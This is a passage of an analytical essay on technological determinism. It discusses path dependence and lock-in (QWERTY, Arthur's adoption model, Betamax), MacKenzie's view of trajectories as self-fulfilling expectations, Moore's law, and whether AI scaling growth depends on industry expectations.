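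One of the theories they tested, from the economist Michael Kremer and the political scientist Rein Taagepera, is that dT/dt = kNT, where T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. A larger population has more potential inventors, and more existing technology gives them more to combine. If technology also allows the population to grow, the process reinforces itself.

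Turchin and his colleagues then used conditions in one century to predict each area's score in the next. Their best model gave these standardised effects:

| Predictor | Effect |
|---|---|
| The area's own score a century earlier | 1.043 |
| Iron-working and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
| Similarity of language to societies with high scores | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes across Eurasia | 0.027 |
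| Agricultural yield | 0.020 |

The large first number mostly reflects societies keeping the weapons they had. The model's term for the square of that score is negative, which indicates that growth slowed at high levels. This may partly reflect the fixed list, because an area that already had most of the 46 technologies could gain few more. The model accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in scores, or 72 per cent without the terms for past scores and cultural similarity. The effect of agricultural yield did not hold in every check.

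Turchin and colleagues found that a society's population, territory, administrative hierarchy, form of government and information systems had no consistent positive effect on its later military technology. They conclude that the technology evolved almost independently of the characteristics of individual societies. Arabia, for instance, adopted much of the Eurasian set of weapons around 300 CE, when its societies were still small, as trade tied it more closely to the Roman and Persian empires.

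This is good evidence against explaining a society's weapons only by its internal politics. It is much weaker evidence that weapons developed without social causes, because population, trade and war are all social. World population was also the same for every society in a given century and generally rose over time, so it could be a proxy for some other worldwide trend.

The study fits Dafoe's theory but does not test its central mechanism, because it contains no direct measure of competition. Closeness to the Silk Routes exposed a society to new ideas as well as to dangerous neighbours. Iron and cavalry gave smiths and riders new possibilities but also threatened anyone who lacked them. Turchin and colleagues call for direct measures of warfare. Their study also combines invention with adoption, and some areas may have acquired new weapons only because a conqueror brought them. Selection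 by conquest would still fit Dafoe's theory, but peaceful copying for prestige or convenience would not.

### How much choice competition leaves

Competition can be weak for generations. Tokugawa Japan went more than two centuries without a serious foreign attack, and London kept its patchwork of power stations for decades while other cities moved ahead. A theory that correctly describes change over a thousand years may therefore offer little guidance about change within a lifetime. Its supporters need to say how quickly selection should act in a particular case. Otherwise they can explain away any exception by saying that competition has not yet had enough time to work.

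Several designs may also be equally competitive. Both the French and the Prussian models gave Japan a modern army, and for simple parts record-playback might have worked about as well as numerical control in American workshops. Competition eliminates bad designs but doesn't determine which of the good ones is adopted, and those may differ greatly in their effects on soldiers or machinists. Constructivists would therefore still have much to explain even if Dafoe is right.

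The hardest problem is competition that people only expect. States often adopt a technology because they fear that a rival will, long before any real contest shows who was right. Merz used this kind of argument in 1917, when he told wartime Britain that leading industrial powers used the most advanced energy technology and that it had to do the same. A government committee later printed a table showing that Britain used less electricity per person than Shanghai. The difference was real, but it did not show that Britain was losing trade for lack of a grid, and Merz had wanted larger power systems for years before the war. A historian cannot easily tell whether rivalry caused such a decision or whether supporters used it to argue for something they already wanted.

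Events sometimes show whether momentum or competition better explains why a project continues. Work on the Manhattan Project went on after Allied investigators found, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near having an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. By then the project had other purposes, a large workforce and enormous factories, and Hughes's concept of momentum explains its last months better than competition with Germany does.

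## Path dependence and increasing returns

Hughes's concept of momentum describes in general terms why mature systems are hard to change. In the same years, the Stanford economists Paul David and W. Brian Arthur developed a more exact explanation, largely independently of the sociologists. They studied increasing returns, the condition in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Under this condition, the outcome of a competition between technologies can depend on its early history, a property economists call path dependence. The competition may end in lock-in, a state in which no single adopter gains by leaving the prevailing technology.

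### David's keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why the top row of letters on a computer keyboard begins with QWERTY when nothing in a computer requires it. His answer starts with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer and, by David's count, the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter. The typebars in Sholes's machine struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, so if a bar jammed she might keep typing the same letter until she lifted the carriage to look. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to make jams less frequent. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let a salesman type the brand name TYPE WRITER using only that row.

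At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival makers soon sold typewriters that did not jam in the same way, including some without typebars. Several had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

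David explained their surrender by three conditions, which arose once people learned to type by touch in the late 1880s:

- **Technical interrelatedness:** a typewriter was worth more to an office if typists already knew its layout, and a layout was worth more to a typist if offices already had the machines.
- **Economies of scale:** the cost of using a layout fell as more people used it, because trained typists and typing lessons became easier to find.
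- **Near-irreversible investment:** a typist who had memorised one layout could not cheaply learn another.

Because of the third condition, manufacturers fitted their machines to the typists. By the 1890s they could rearrange the keys at little cost, but typists could not change their habits. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm.

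David claimed that a small early lead had decided which keyboard layout prevailed, and that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". These claims need different evidence, because a keyboard could succeed because of an early lead without being worse than its rivals.

### Arthur's model

Arthur put the argument into mathematical form in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published a revised version in 1989. He begins with an island where many people get cars at about the same time and have no preference for either side of the road. As more drivers choose one side, the others have more reason to join them. Everyone will end up on the same side, but a small event, such as a dog running into the road, might decide which, so nobody can say beforehand.

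In the model, people choose permanently between technologies A and B, one person at a time. Suppose half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. The two kinds of people arrive in random order, and anyone for whom A and B are equal in value chooses the one she initially valued at 10.

At first, each adopter chooses the technology she prefers. Suppose A then has nine adopters and B four. A newcomer who prefers B would get a payoff of 10 + (0.5 × 4) = 12 from B, but 8 + (0.5 × 9) = 12.5 from A. She chooses A, and so will everyone after her, because each new adoption widens the gap. Once either technology leads by five adopters, the market is locked in to it.

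Until then the lead rises or falls by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings on a series of coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a technical note, therefore treats the model as a case of "gambler's ruin", a classic problem in probability. Lock-in is certain because one technology will eventually lead by five, and each has a one-half chance of winning.

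The expected wait is 25 adopters. If A's lead is *d*, the next adopter changes it to *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, whose squares average *d*² + 1. The square of the lead therefore grows by an average of one per adopter, and it has to reach 5² = 25.

Early adopters have great influence in this model. When A leads by *d*, its chance of winning is (*d* + 5)/10. A first adopter who picks A raises its chance from 50 to 60 per cent, and a lead of three raises it to 80. Someone who arrives after lock-in has no influence.

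Arthur contrasted increasing returns with diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites. Newcomers then turn to whichever technology has fallen behind, and in his model the market ends up evenly split, whatever the order of arrival. Under increasing returns, the early order of arrival has a permanent effect, and even an observer who knows everyone's tastes cannot predict the winner. The two outcomes in the example are equally good, but if B improved faster with use than A, an early run of people who preferred A could still make the worse technology win.

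Increasing returns alone do not make an outcome contingent. If everyone preferred technology A at the start, the first adopter would choose it, the rest would follow, and A would win every time. In the model, the outcome is contingent only if adopters have different preferences and returns keep growing with adoption. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of further adoption level off.

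David illustrated the same kind of process with an urn of coloured balls. Each time someone draws a ball at random, they put it back and add another of the same colour. In this simple version, the proportions gradually settle at a level that depends on the early draws, so path dependence can leave more than one colour with a substantial share. If the leading colour's advantage grows strongly enough, its share approaches 100 per cent.

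### The typing trials

David based his claim that QWERTY was the wrong system partly on wartime experiments by the US Navy. These had supposedly shown that the keyboard patented by August Dvorak would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of their return to full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior.

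*Typing Errors*, their later article in *Reason* (1996), describes how they searched several major libraries for the Navy's report before finding a copy with a group of Dvorak enthusiasts in a Vermont farmhouse. The Navy had retrained 14 typists on the Dvorak keyboard, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute after 83 hours. Another 18 typists took further training on QWERTY, starting at 29 words a minute and improving by only 28 per cent.

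The two groups' gains are not comparable. The experimenters measured the Dvorak group by its first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group they averaged the first four tests and the last four, because three typists had scored zero at the start. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and according to a later investigator he ran the experiment himself.

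That investigator, Earle Strong, conducted a trial for the US General Services Administration in the 1950s. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. When they then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, they improved more slowly. Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of retraining. A text quoted in *Dvorak keyboard*, an internet forum thread, says that old letters cast doubt on his neutrality, but a forum post is weak evidence for this.

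Strong's first result is consistent with lock-in. His typists had used QWERTY for years, so even a better layout might not have been worth learning. His second result is more damaging to David's argument, since the Dvorak typists gained less from extra practice even after they had caught up. Their old habits may have held them back, and only a fair comparison of beginners could rule that out. But studies of hand and finger movements found differences of only a few percentage points between the layouts. Any advantage of Dvorak's design is probably small, and QWERTY is not the strong example of a costly mistake that economists have taken it to be.

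Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute David's history. They found newspaper reports of many speed contests in 1888 and 1889, and in some of these, typists on rival keyboards did extremely well. One man typed 179 words in one minute on the Caligraph, which had a different layout. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to their own users' needs.

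If Kay is right, merit explains much of QWERTY's original success, but not why people kept the layout after typebars disappeared. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that anyone can now rearrange a computer keyboard for free, and that few people do. However, David stressed the cost of retraining typists, which free software does not remove.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argued that economists had run together claims of very different strength. They distinguished three:

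- **First degree:** an early choice has lasting effects, but does no harm. A man who happens to part his hair on the left may do so all his life and lose nothing.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out to be a poor one, but nobody could have known that at the time.
- **Third degree:** people knew, or could have found out, that something better was achievable, and still did not get it.

Liebowitz and Margolis thought the first two kinds of path dependence common and compatible with standard economics, but doubted that the third, in which people end up with an inferior technology they could have avoided, occurs often. They argued that someone who knows a neglected technology will be better once many people use it can buy the rights, pay early adopters to use it, and recover the money later. They tested this argument on a table of Arthur's in which technology A pays the first adopter more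 but technology B pays more in the long run. Assuming 100 eventual adopters, they calculated that B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 on attracting early adopters, against 1,450 for A's owner, and so could outbid A's owner.

The history of the video recorder supports them. Sony launched its Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that held more tape. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling VHS machines that could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Sony's substantial lead had not locked in the market, because many buyers wanted a longer recording time than Betamax offered.

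But Sony and its rivals owned their formats, whereas Arthur had assumed technologies that are open to all. Nobody could charge later typists for the benefit of sharing a layout. Dvorak held a patent on his keyboard, but it gave him no means of retraining the country's typists. Third-degree path dependence is also hard to find because of how Liebowitz and Margolis define it. They count the existing outcome as efficient if organising a general switch would cost more than it gained, no matter how much people would have preferred the alternative at the start.

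The dispute became heated because it had implications for policy. Opponents of Microsoft used lock-in arguments in an antitrust case in 1995. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David answered that the policy implications were subtler than his critics presumed, and generally quite different. Whether markets choose badly is a separate question from whether technology can develop in only one way. Even first-degree path dependence counts against the idea that it can, because if two designs are equally good and one prevails by accident, engineering did not determine the result.

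### Reactors and railway gauges

Most nuclear power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call "light" water, to carry away heat and slow down neutrons. In a 1990 study whose abstract is reproduced in the blog post *Nuclear power reactors* (2011), Robin Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other technologies. He attributes its dominance largely to the US Navy, which adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily. When a market for civilian nuclear power appeared, light water had a long head start, and it was entrenched by the time its competitors were ready.

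Light water's head start is easier to establish than its inferiority. Under increasing returns, a rejected technology never receives the investment and experience that might have improved it, so nobody can observe how good it would have become. Britain built a series of gas-cooled reactors of its own design, and several ran years late and far over budget. Canada kept to heavy-water reactors. Light water therefore did not displace its rivals everywhere, and their record does not show that choosing it was a clear mistake.

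Cowan later built a model of competition between technologies whose merits nobody knows at the start. Each use of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about it, so even cautious buyers come to favour whatever others have tried. In principle, a central planner could do better by paying for experiments with the neglected options.

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, gives cleaner evidence because engineers' judgement sometimes conflicted with the need to connect. According to *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, new railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they joined, even where engineers favoured a different one. A company that later wanted to change gauge had to persuade its neighbours as well as move its own rails.

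### Lock-in in the laboratory

Case histories cannot show what would have happened if the losing technology had won, but experimenters can decide in advance which option is better. Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, had groups of four choose repeatedly between two platforms. Each group contained two types of player, like buyers and sellers, who earned more when the opposite type joined them and less when they shared a platform with their own type. In some markets the worse platform had a monopoly for the first third of the rounds. The players never got stuck on the worse platform in any of sixty markets, a result Klein (2009) welcomed in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*. Morgan, Hossain and Minor (2011) again found that markets tipped to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality.

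Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the 2009 experiment with Norwegian students and got much the same result. They then changed a single payoff. In one version, a player earned 24 points before fees, instead of 13, if she was on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type but without the other player of her own type. Nobody could earn this once all four had settled on the same platform, so under standard theory the change should make no difference. Yet the better platform's share was below 30 per cent in the last ten rounds, whereas in the original game it had stayed above 80 per cent from early on. Players seem to have gone back to whatever had once paid them well. Heggedal and Helland also found that an initial monopoly for the worse platform did lasting harm.

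The experiments show that needing to use the same platform as others does not inevitably trap people, and that small features of a market can decide whether it does. They are a poor test of David's explanation because the players could switch platforms in every round without penalty, whereas David's typists would have lost months of practice by switching.

More recent theory comes closer to that situation. *Should I stay or should I go?* (Biglaiser, Crémer and Veiga, 2021) models users who get occasional chances to leave an established platform. Each may prefer to wait until others have moved, so they may all stay even when everyone would be better off on the new platform.

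The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied similar reasoning to her own field in a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*. She argued that some research ideas succeed because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks made slow progress for decades, until researchers ran them on graphics processors developed for video games. Chipmakers then designed new processors around the arithmetic of neural networks, which raised the relative cost of pursuing ideas that need a different kind of machine. This case meets all three of David's conditions. As with reactors, though, nobody can tell how well the neglected ideas would have done with the same support.

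### From open choice to apparent autonomy

Arthur's model supplies a mechanism for Hughes's view that constructivism suits young systems and determinism mature ones. A historian studying the first few adopters would find people with different tastes and an outcome that could have gone either way. After lock-in, the technology would spread regardless of any newcomer's preferences. Someone who valued B at 10 and A at 8, before counting the benefits of other people's adoption, would still choose A, and if she refused, the next newcomer would choose it anyway. David wrote that such people are free to choose, but that their behaviour is "held fast in the grip of events long forgotten".

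Lock-in fits the looser version of the autonomy thesis, which is about loss of control. The strict version fails even after lock-in, because each adopter faces the accumulated choices of other adopters. Such a situation can be reversed, as it was in Sweden in 1967. No Swedish driver could safely have changed sides of the road alone, but the government moved the whole country from the left to the right in one day.

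Closure and lock-in can each occur without the other. Dvorak's supporters were still urging people to abandon QWERTY in the early 1970s, long after it had locked in. A group may also agree on the best design of a cheap tool that each member could easily replace, but that design will last only as long as the agreement. Sociologists detect closure in what people write and argue about, while economists look for lock-in in market shares and switching costs. Switching costs help explain why a design outlives the people who agreed on it.

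The economists take as given much of what the sociologists explain. Arthur's adopters arrive with fixed values of 10 and 8, whereas racing cyclists changed their minds about what an air-filled tyre was for. His "historical small events" are whatever the observer's model leaves out. The order in which adopters arrive, for example, looks like chance to an economist but may have causes that a historian can trace to a salesman or a committee.

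### When intervention is cheap

Constructivists can say that a design is easier to change before closure, but their concepts do not indicate by how much. Arthur's model does. Suppose that a government wants B to win in the worked example, and pays each newcomer just enough to choose it. The most expensive case is the one in which every newcomer prefers A:

| A's lead when payments begin | First payment | Total until B leads by five |
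|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 52.5 |
| 25 | 14.5 | 217.5 |

The cost rises much faster than the lead, because a late start requires larger payments to more people. With A ahead by 25, for example, paying each newcomer 10 would change nobody's choice, even among those who prefer B. Arthur warned that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance is on a "razor-edge", since a small subsidy does nothing and a large one may drive out the leader. He advised a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process towards it at the start. Firms drew a similar lesson. *W. Brian Arthur*, a profile on the Santa Fe Institute's website, quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

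The government in the table knows that B is better, how fast each technology improves and how close the market is to lock-in. Real governments seldom know any of this in time. Arthur cited the controversy over solar energy subsidies, where nobody could be sure of the eventual returns. The British scholar David Collingridge had already argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is still easy to change, and that by the time the effects are plain, change has become expensive. Changing the keyboard in 1880 would have affected only about 5,000 typewriters and hardly any touch typists, but a reformer would have had no reason to expect that touch typing would soon make the layout matter.

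## Technological trajectories as self-fulfilling prophecies

Arthur and David explained how one of several rival technologies can come to dominate a market. They said less about what happens afterwards, when engineers may keep improving the winner in the same direction for decades. Economists call such a sustained direction of improvement a technological trajectory. Some thought these trajectories were natural, but the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that they continue largely because people expect them to.

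### Natural trajectories and paradigms

The American economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter doubted that firms maximise profit, because a firm cannot tell whether information is worth its price until it has paid for it. They thought firms follow routines while results are satisfactory, and otherwise look for improvements close to what they already do. Each success becomes the starting point for the next search. After the Douglas DC-3 appeared in the 1930s, for example, engineers spent about two decades developing the potential of metal-skinned, low-winged airliners with piston engines. Nelson and Winter called such patterns "natural trajectories", and thought that some of them, such as the mechanisation of manual work, occurred in many industries.

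In 1982 the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi added the idea of a "technological paradigm", adapted from Thomas Kuhn's account of science. A paradigm is a shared model of which problems engineers should solve and which principles and materials they should use. A trajectory is the normal progress engineers make within a paradigm. Dosi accepted that economic and social forces help select a paradigm, but he wrote that a path, once established, shows "a momentum of its own".

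MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, objects that "natural" has two meanings. It can describe what people do as a matter of course, which is how Nelson and Winter mostly used it, or what nature produces. The word "trajectory" suggests the second meaning, because a person who throws a stone chooses its initial direction but only physical forces act on it after that. MacKenzie agrees that technical change follows persistent patterns, and even that these have momentum, but "never momentum of its own".

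His main example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for instance by a factor of ten every five years. Designers used such estimates to judge what their competitors would offer. The designer of the ETA 10 decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him better chips would probably make it about four times as fast, so he used multiple processors to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

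The forecast limited designers' ambition as well as encouraging it. A faster machine carried a greater risk of failure, and few customers would pay more than $20 million. Managers used the expected rate of improvement to judge what was realistic. MacKenzie concludes that a trajectory is an institution, which lasts because people have interests in it and base their plans on its continuing.

The ETA 10 also shows how much fulfilling an expectation can depend on advances made by others. The designer chose the target, but he could reach it with a modest number of processors only because chips had become four times faster. If chip speed had improved by only 50 percent, he would have needed a nearly sevenfold speedup from parallel processing. MacKenzie himself warned that many technological predictions fail, and that the material world helps determine which patterns can become institutions.

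### Missile accuracy

Engineers made American ballistic missiles far more accurate between the 1950s and the 1980s. MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* that this was not an inevitable result of technical change. The US Navy designed Polaris, its first submarine-launched missile, mainly to threaten cities, which required only moderate accuracy. The Navy began a large programme to improve accuracy only in the 1970s, when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger wanted more options for attacking military targets. Supporters of greater accuracy therefore had to win an argument about nuclear strategy before engineers got the money to pursue it.

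Missiles and long-range airliners both use inertial navigation, which tracks a vehicle's position by sensing its rotation and acceleration, but the technology developed differently in civil aviation. Once airliners' systems drifted by only about a nautical mile per hour of flight, airlines cared more about cost and reliability than about further accuracy. Boeing chose the laser gyroscope, which senses rotation with light instead of a spinning rotor, for the navigation systems of its 757 and 767. MacKenzie considers this choice the most important event in the laser gyroscope's acceptance.

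The comparison is good evidence that inertial guidance had no single direction of improvement. It is weaker evidence that expectations kept missile accuracy rising, because the Air Force and later the Navy had military reasons to want greater accuracy. MacKenzie's case for a self-fulfilling prophecy rests on people who feared that accurate missiles would tempt a government to strike first, but did not resist them because they assumed no arms control agreement could stop the improvement. He calls their failure to oppose the improvement only one of the factors that made it possible.

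### How a promise becomes a requirement

The Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip studied how expectations gain this kind of force. In their account, researchers first point to an opportunity and promise a result. If funders and colleagues accept the promise, it goes onto an agenda, and the researchers receive money and time to pursue it. Other people then begin to plan around the result and turn a vague hope into specifications. By then the researchers have to deliver, and a firm or government that stays out has to explain why. Partial success leads to new promises, which restart the cycle.

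Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that this conversion happens at several connected levels, from particular developments to the culture at large. One of his cases is the worldwide race for high-definition television. European governments and firms backed a system called HD-MAC, partly because they feared depending on a Japanese standard. Both systems relied on analogue transmission, and American engineers overtook them with a digital design. The promise of high-definition television had led governments to fund HD-MAC but was not enough to make it succeed, and Europe gave it up in 1993.

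Promoters can strengthen a promise by describing the result as urgent or morally necessary. Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, quotes an American commerce official who said of nanotechnology in 2004 that "it would be unethical, in my view, to attempt to halt" progress. Joly also observes that calling a trend a "law" makes it look inescapable, even when it depends on people's money and effort. Alternatives to the promised technology lose support. He cites agricultural research, where investment in genetically modified crops has locked out ecological farming methods that might have wide benefits.

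### A model of keeping pace

A small model can show when expectations decide an outcome. Suppose that many identical firms must each choose whether to pay for the next generation of a technology on schedule. Let *c* be the cost of doing so, and *p* the share of the other firms that each one expects to keep pace. A firm that invests gains 2 whatever the others do. It also gains up to 10 more if others keep pace, because it can then buy suitable equipment and sell to makers of compatible products. Its net gain is

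2 + 10*p* − *c*

so it invests if *p* is greater than (*c* − 2)/10.

If investing costs 7, a firm invests when it expects more than half of the others to invest. When all firms expect everyone to invest, they all do, and each earns 5. When they all expect no one to invest, no one does, because a lone investor would lose 5. Either expectation comes true. An even split would not last, because a slight rise in confidence would lead every firm to invest and a slight fall would lead them all to stop.

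Physical limits enter through the cost, which rises as the next improvement becomes harder:

| Cost of keeping pace | Share of others a firm must expect to invest | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All invest |
| 4 | More than 20% | All invest, or none |
| 7 | More than 50% | All invest, or none |
| 11 | More than 90% | All invest, or none |
| 13 | No share is enough | None invest |

When the cost is 1, firms take the opportunity regardless of what they expect from others, much as a determinist would predict. When it is 13, they turn it down even if they expect every other firm to take it. Expectations decide the outcome only between these extremes, and a trend becomes more fragile as its cost rises.

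Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes per second, reached such a limit. Around 2000, Intel expected to sell 10-gigahertz processors within about a decade, but clock speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz because the chips produced too much heat.

A prophecy can also be self-fulfilling even when no single firm can stop it. If the cost is 7 and one firm in a hundred drops out, that firm gives up its gain of 5 and the rest carry on.

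Rivalry can produce the same behaviour with a worse result. Suppose investing brings a firm only 2 − *c*, while a firm that does not invest falls behind and loses 10*p* to its rivals. The difference between investing and not investing is still 2 + 10*p* − *c*, so firms make the same choices. But at a cost of 7, each firm loses 5 if all invest and nothing if all refrain. No firm wants to refrain alone, because it would lose 10. This version is closer to the arms race, and to firms that mechanise because they assume their competitors will.

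### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. MacKenzie complained that scholars studied its effects and published almost nothing on its causes. Mollick (2006) responded with a history of the law and found that it was a series of different predictions under one name.

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the first prediction in 1965. Putting more components on a chip spread the cost of the silicon but also raised the chance that a defect would ruin the chip, so at any time a certain number of components gave the lowest cost per component. That number had been doubling every year. Moore drew a line through five points and forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which proved quite accurate. In 1975 he changed the expected doubling time to two years. Mollick calculates that the density of memory chips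 then doubled about every 26 months until the mid-1990s.

The industry later coordinated its plans deliberately. In the early 1990s the American Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing roadmaps, which set targets for about fifteen years ahead and identified problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. A maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, could aim for the same year as its customers and the chemical suppliers. In the model, a roadmap helps firms settle on the outcome in which they all invest.

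Ceruzzi (2005), a historian of computing, drew the opposite conclusion from the same trend. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, he argued that the steady growth of chip density was a case of determinism, and he asked fellow historians to take it seriously. Misa (2019) looked for a middle ground, in which economic and political structures favour some technologies over others.

A steady curve doesn't show whether expectations or technical opportunity sustains a trend, because institutions can also keep progress steady. It would help to know whether the trend held before people planned around it and whether it survived the end of the roadmap. If expectations sustain the trend, it should be weaker or less regular without them, even when engineers know how to continue it. Removing those expectations should make little difference if technical opportunity sustains it.

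The Technium, a website by the writer Kevin Kelly, describes a trend that seems to pass the first part of this test. A curve of vehicle speeds, drawn before the launch of Sputnik in 1957, implied that people would reach the Moon decades earlier than space enthusiasts expected. Since hardly anyone believed the curve, belief in it cannot have caused the landings. But people tend to remember the curves that came true. The landings also depended on Cold War budgets, and the last one took place in 1972, after that funding had declined.

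Chip density also grew rapidly before anyone planned around Moore's law. The law got its name only in the mid-1970s, and Moore told Mollick that he doubted anybody was basing business plans on his 1975 forecast. This supports Ceruzzi. But the early trend was less regular than it looks. Moore's graph contained no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he left out products that fell well short of what manufacturers could make. His Intel co-founder Robert Noyce reprinted the graph in 1977 without explaining this, and readers saw almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth.

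Competition then made the pace more regular, a decade before the roadmaps. American firms developing 64-kilobit memory chips ran into delays when they tried to introduce techniques they would need for the next generation. Earlier, this would probably have made the whole generation late, but this time Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years ahead of most American rivals. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for these chips. Firms learned that they had to keep up with the expected schedule and avoid delaying a product by attempting too large an advance. The pressure had political as well as technical causes, since the Japanese government had paid about a quarter of a billion dollars towards joint research.

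Some of the industry's expectations also failed. Moore's 1975 forecast assumed that a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, would soon allow much denser chips, but natural background radiation caused errors in it, and the industry's belief in continued progress was not enough to make it succeed. Many engineers expected the standard method of lithography to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some firms paid for expensive alternatives, but engineers kept improving the standard method and progress continued.

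The roadmaps did not determine the pace either. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 0.18-micrometre features for 2001, but leading manufacturers were selling them in 1999. Firms may have used the roadmap as a target to beat, in which case it still affected their plans.

The international roadmap that succeeded the American ones published its last edition in 2016. Leading manufacturers kept raising chip density, which suggests that the trend did not depend on that document, but progress was less even. Intel's next generation of chips came years late, and GlobalFoundries, another large manufacturer, stopped pursuing the smallest features in 2018 because of the cost. The model predicts such difficulties when physical limits raise the cost of keeping pace. They are not a clean test of the role of expectations, because engineers started a successor roadmap, large customers continued to plan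 with their suppliers, and the old roadmap ended partly because the trend was already faltering.

On this evidence, Ceruzzi was right that technical opportunity mattered a great deal, since planning could not have kept components shrinking for sixty years if the physics had not allowed it. MacKenzie's account better explains why so many firms moved at nearly the same speed.

### Scaling trends in AI

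In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Allan Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, said that scaling laws had given people something like "our generation's Moore's law". He thought they seemed to let people predict years in advance how large and capable AI models would be.

This comparison covers two different regularities. The first, a scaling law in the strict sense, relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, when other resources were not a bottleneck, a language model's error fell by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase in computing power. Expectations cannot change this relation, because a developer who doubts it will get the same error from the same training run. The second regularity is the growth of models over time, which the scaling law does not predict. That growth depends on how much companies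 decide to spend, so only this second trend can be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Spending began to grow before the scaling laws had a name. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the computing power used to train notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since around 2010. At first, a laboratory could keep pace by buying more graphics processors, so researchers needed little confidence in what others would do. By 2025 the largest companies were committing tens of billions of dollars a year to data centres. At that cost, expectations about rivals, suppliers and future customers matter much more.

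*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that the belief that AI will transform society reinforces itself because it pressures people to get there first. The paper traces this reasoning to the computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 listed the desire for competitive advantage among the forces that would produce superhuman machines. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reasoned similarly in September 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that he saw a greater risk in moving too slowly.

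Fisher and Severini study arguments about the future, not investment decisions, so their work cannot show how much companies would spend if those companies held different beliefs. Paying customers also give companies a reason to invest. A loss of confidence among investors would be a useful test, provided that extra computing power still improved models as before. If spending then collapsed, expectations had been sustaining it. If revenue from users kept it growing, expectations had mattered less. A fall in spending after the scaling relation broke down would instead point to a technical limit.

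Even if expectations sustain the trend, a company that stops believing in it may be unable to end it. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that competition "forces us through" the door that a new technology opens. The rivalry version of the model gives the same result for an industry of a hundred firms. But far fewer companies train the largest AI models, so each one's decision matters more. If one of five equal rivals withdrew, each of the others would still face three of its four competitors. In the model, they would then keep investing at a cost of 7, but not at a cost of 11.

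## Simultaneous invention and convergent design

Determinists argue that if several people independently invent the same thing, the invention was due, because the others would have produced it without any one of them. An article in The Psychologist applies this reasoning to Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan, who both patented electric lamps. If either man had never been born, "the technology would have emerged anyway". Heilbroner also relied on simultaneous discovery when he argued that technology has a single avenue of advance.

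### From Ogburn and Thomas to Merton

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", which listed independent discoveries and inventions. The list contained 148 cases, according to *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011). They included the calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and natural selection, which occurred to both Darwin and Wallace.

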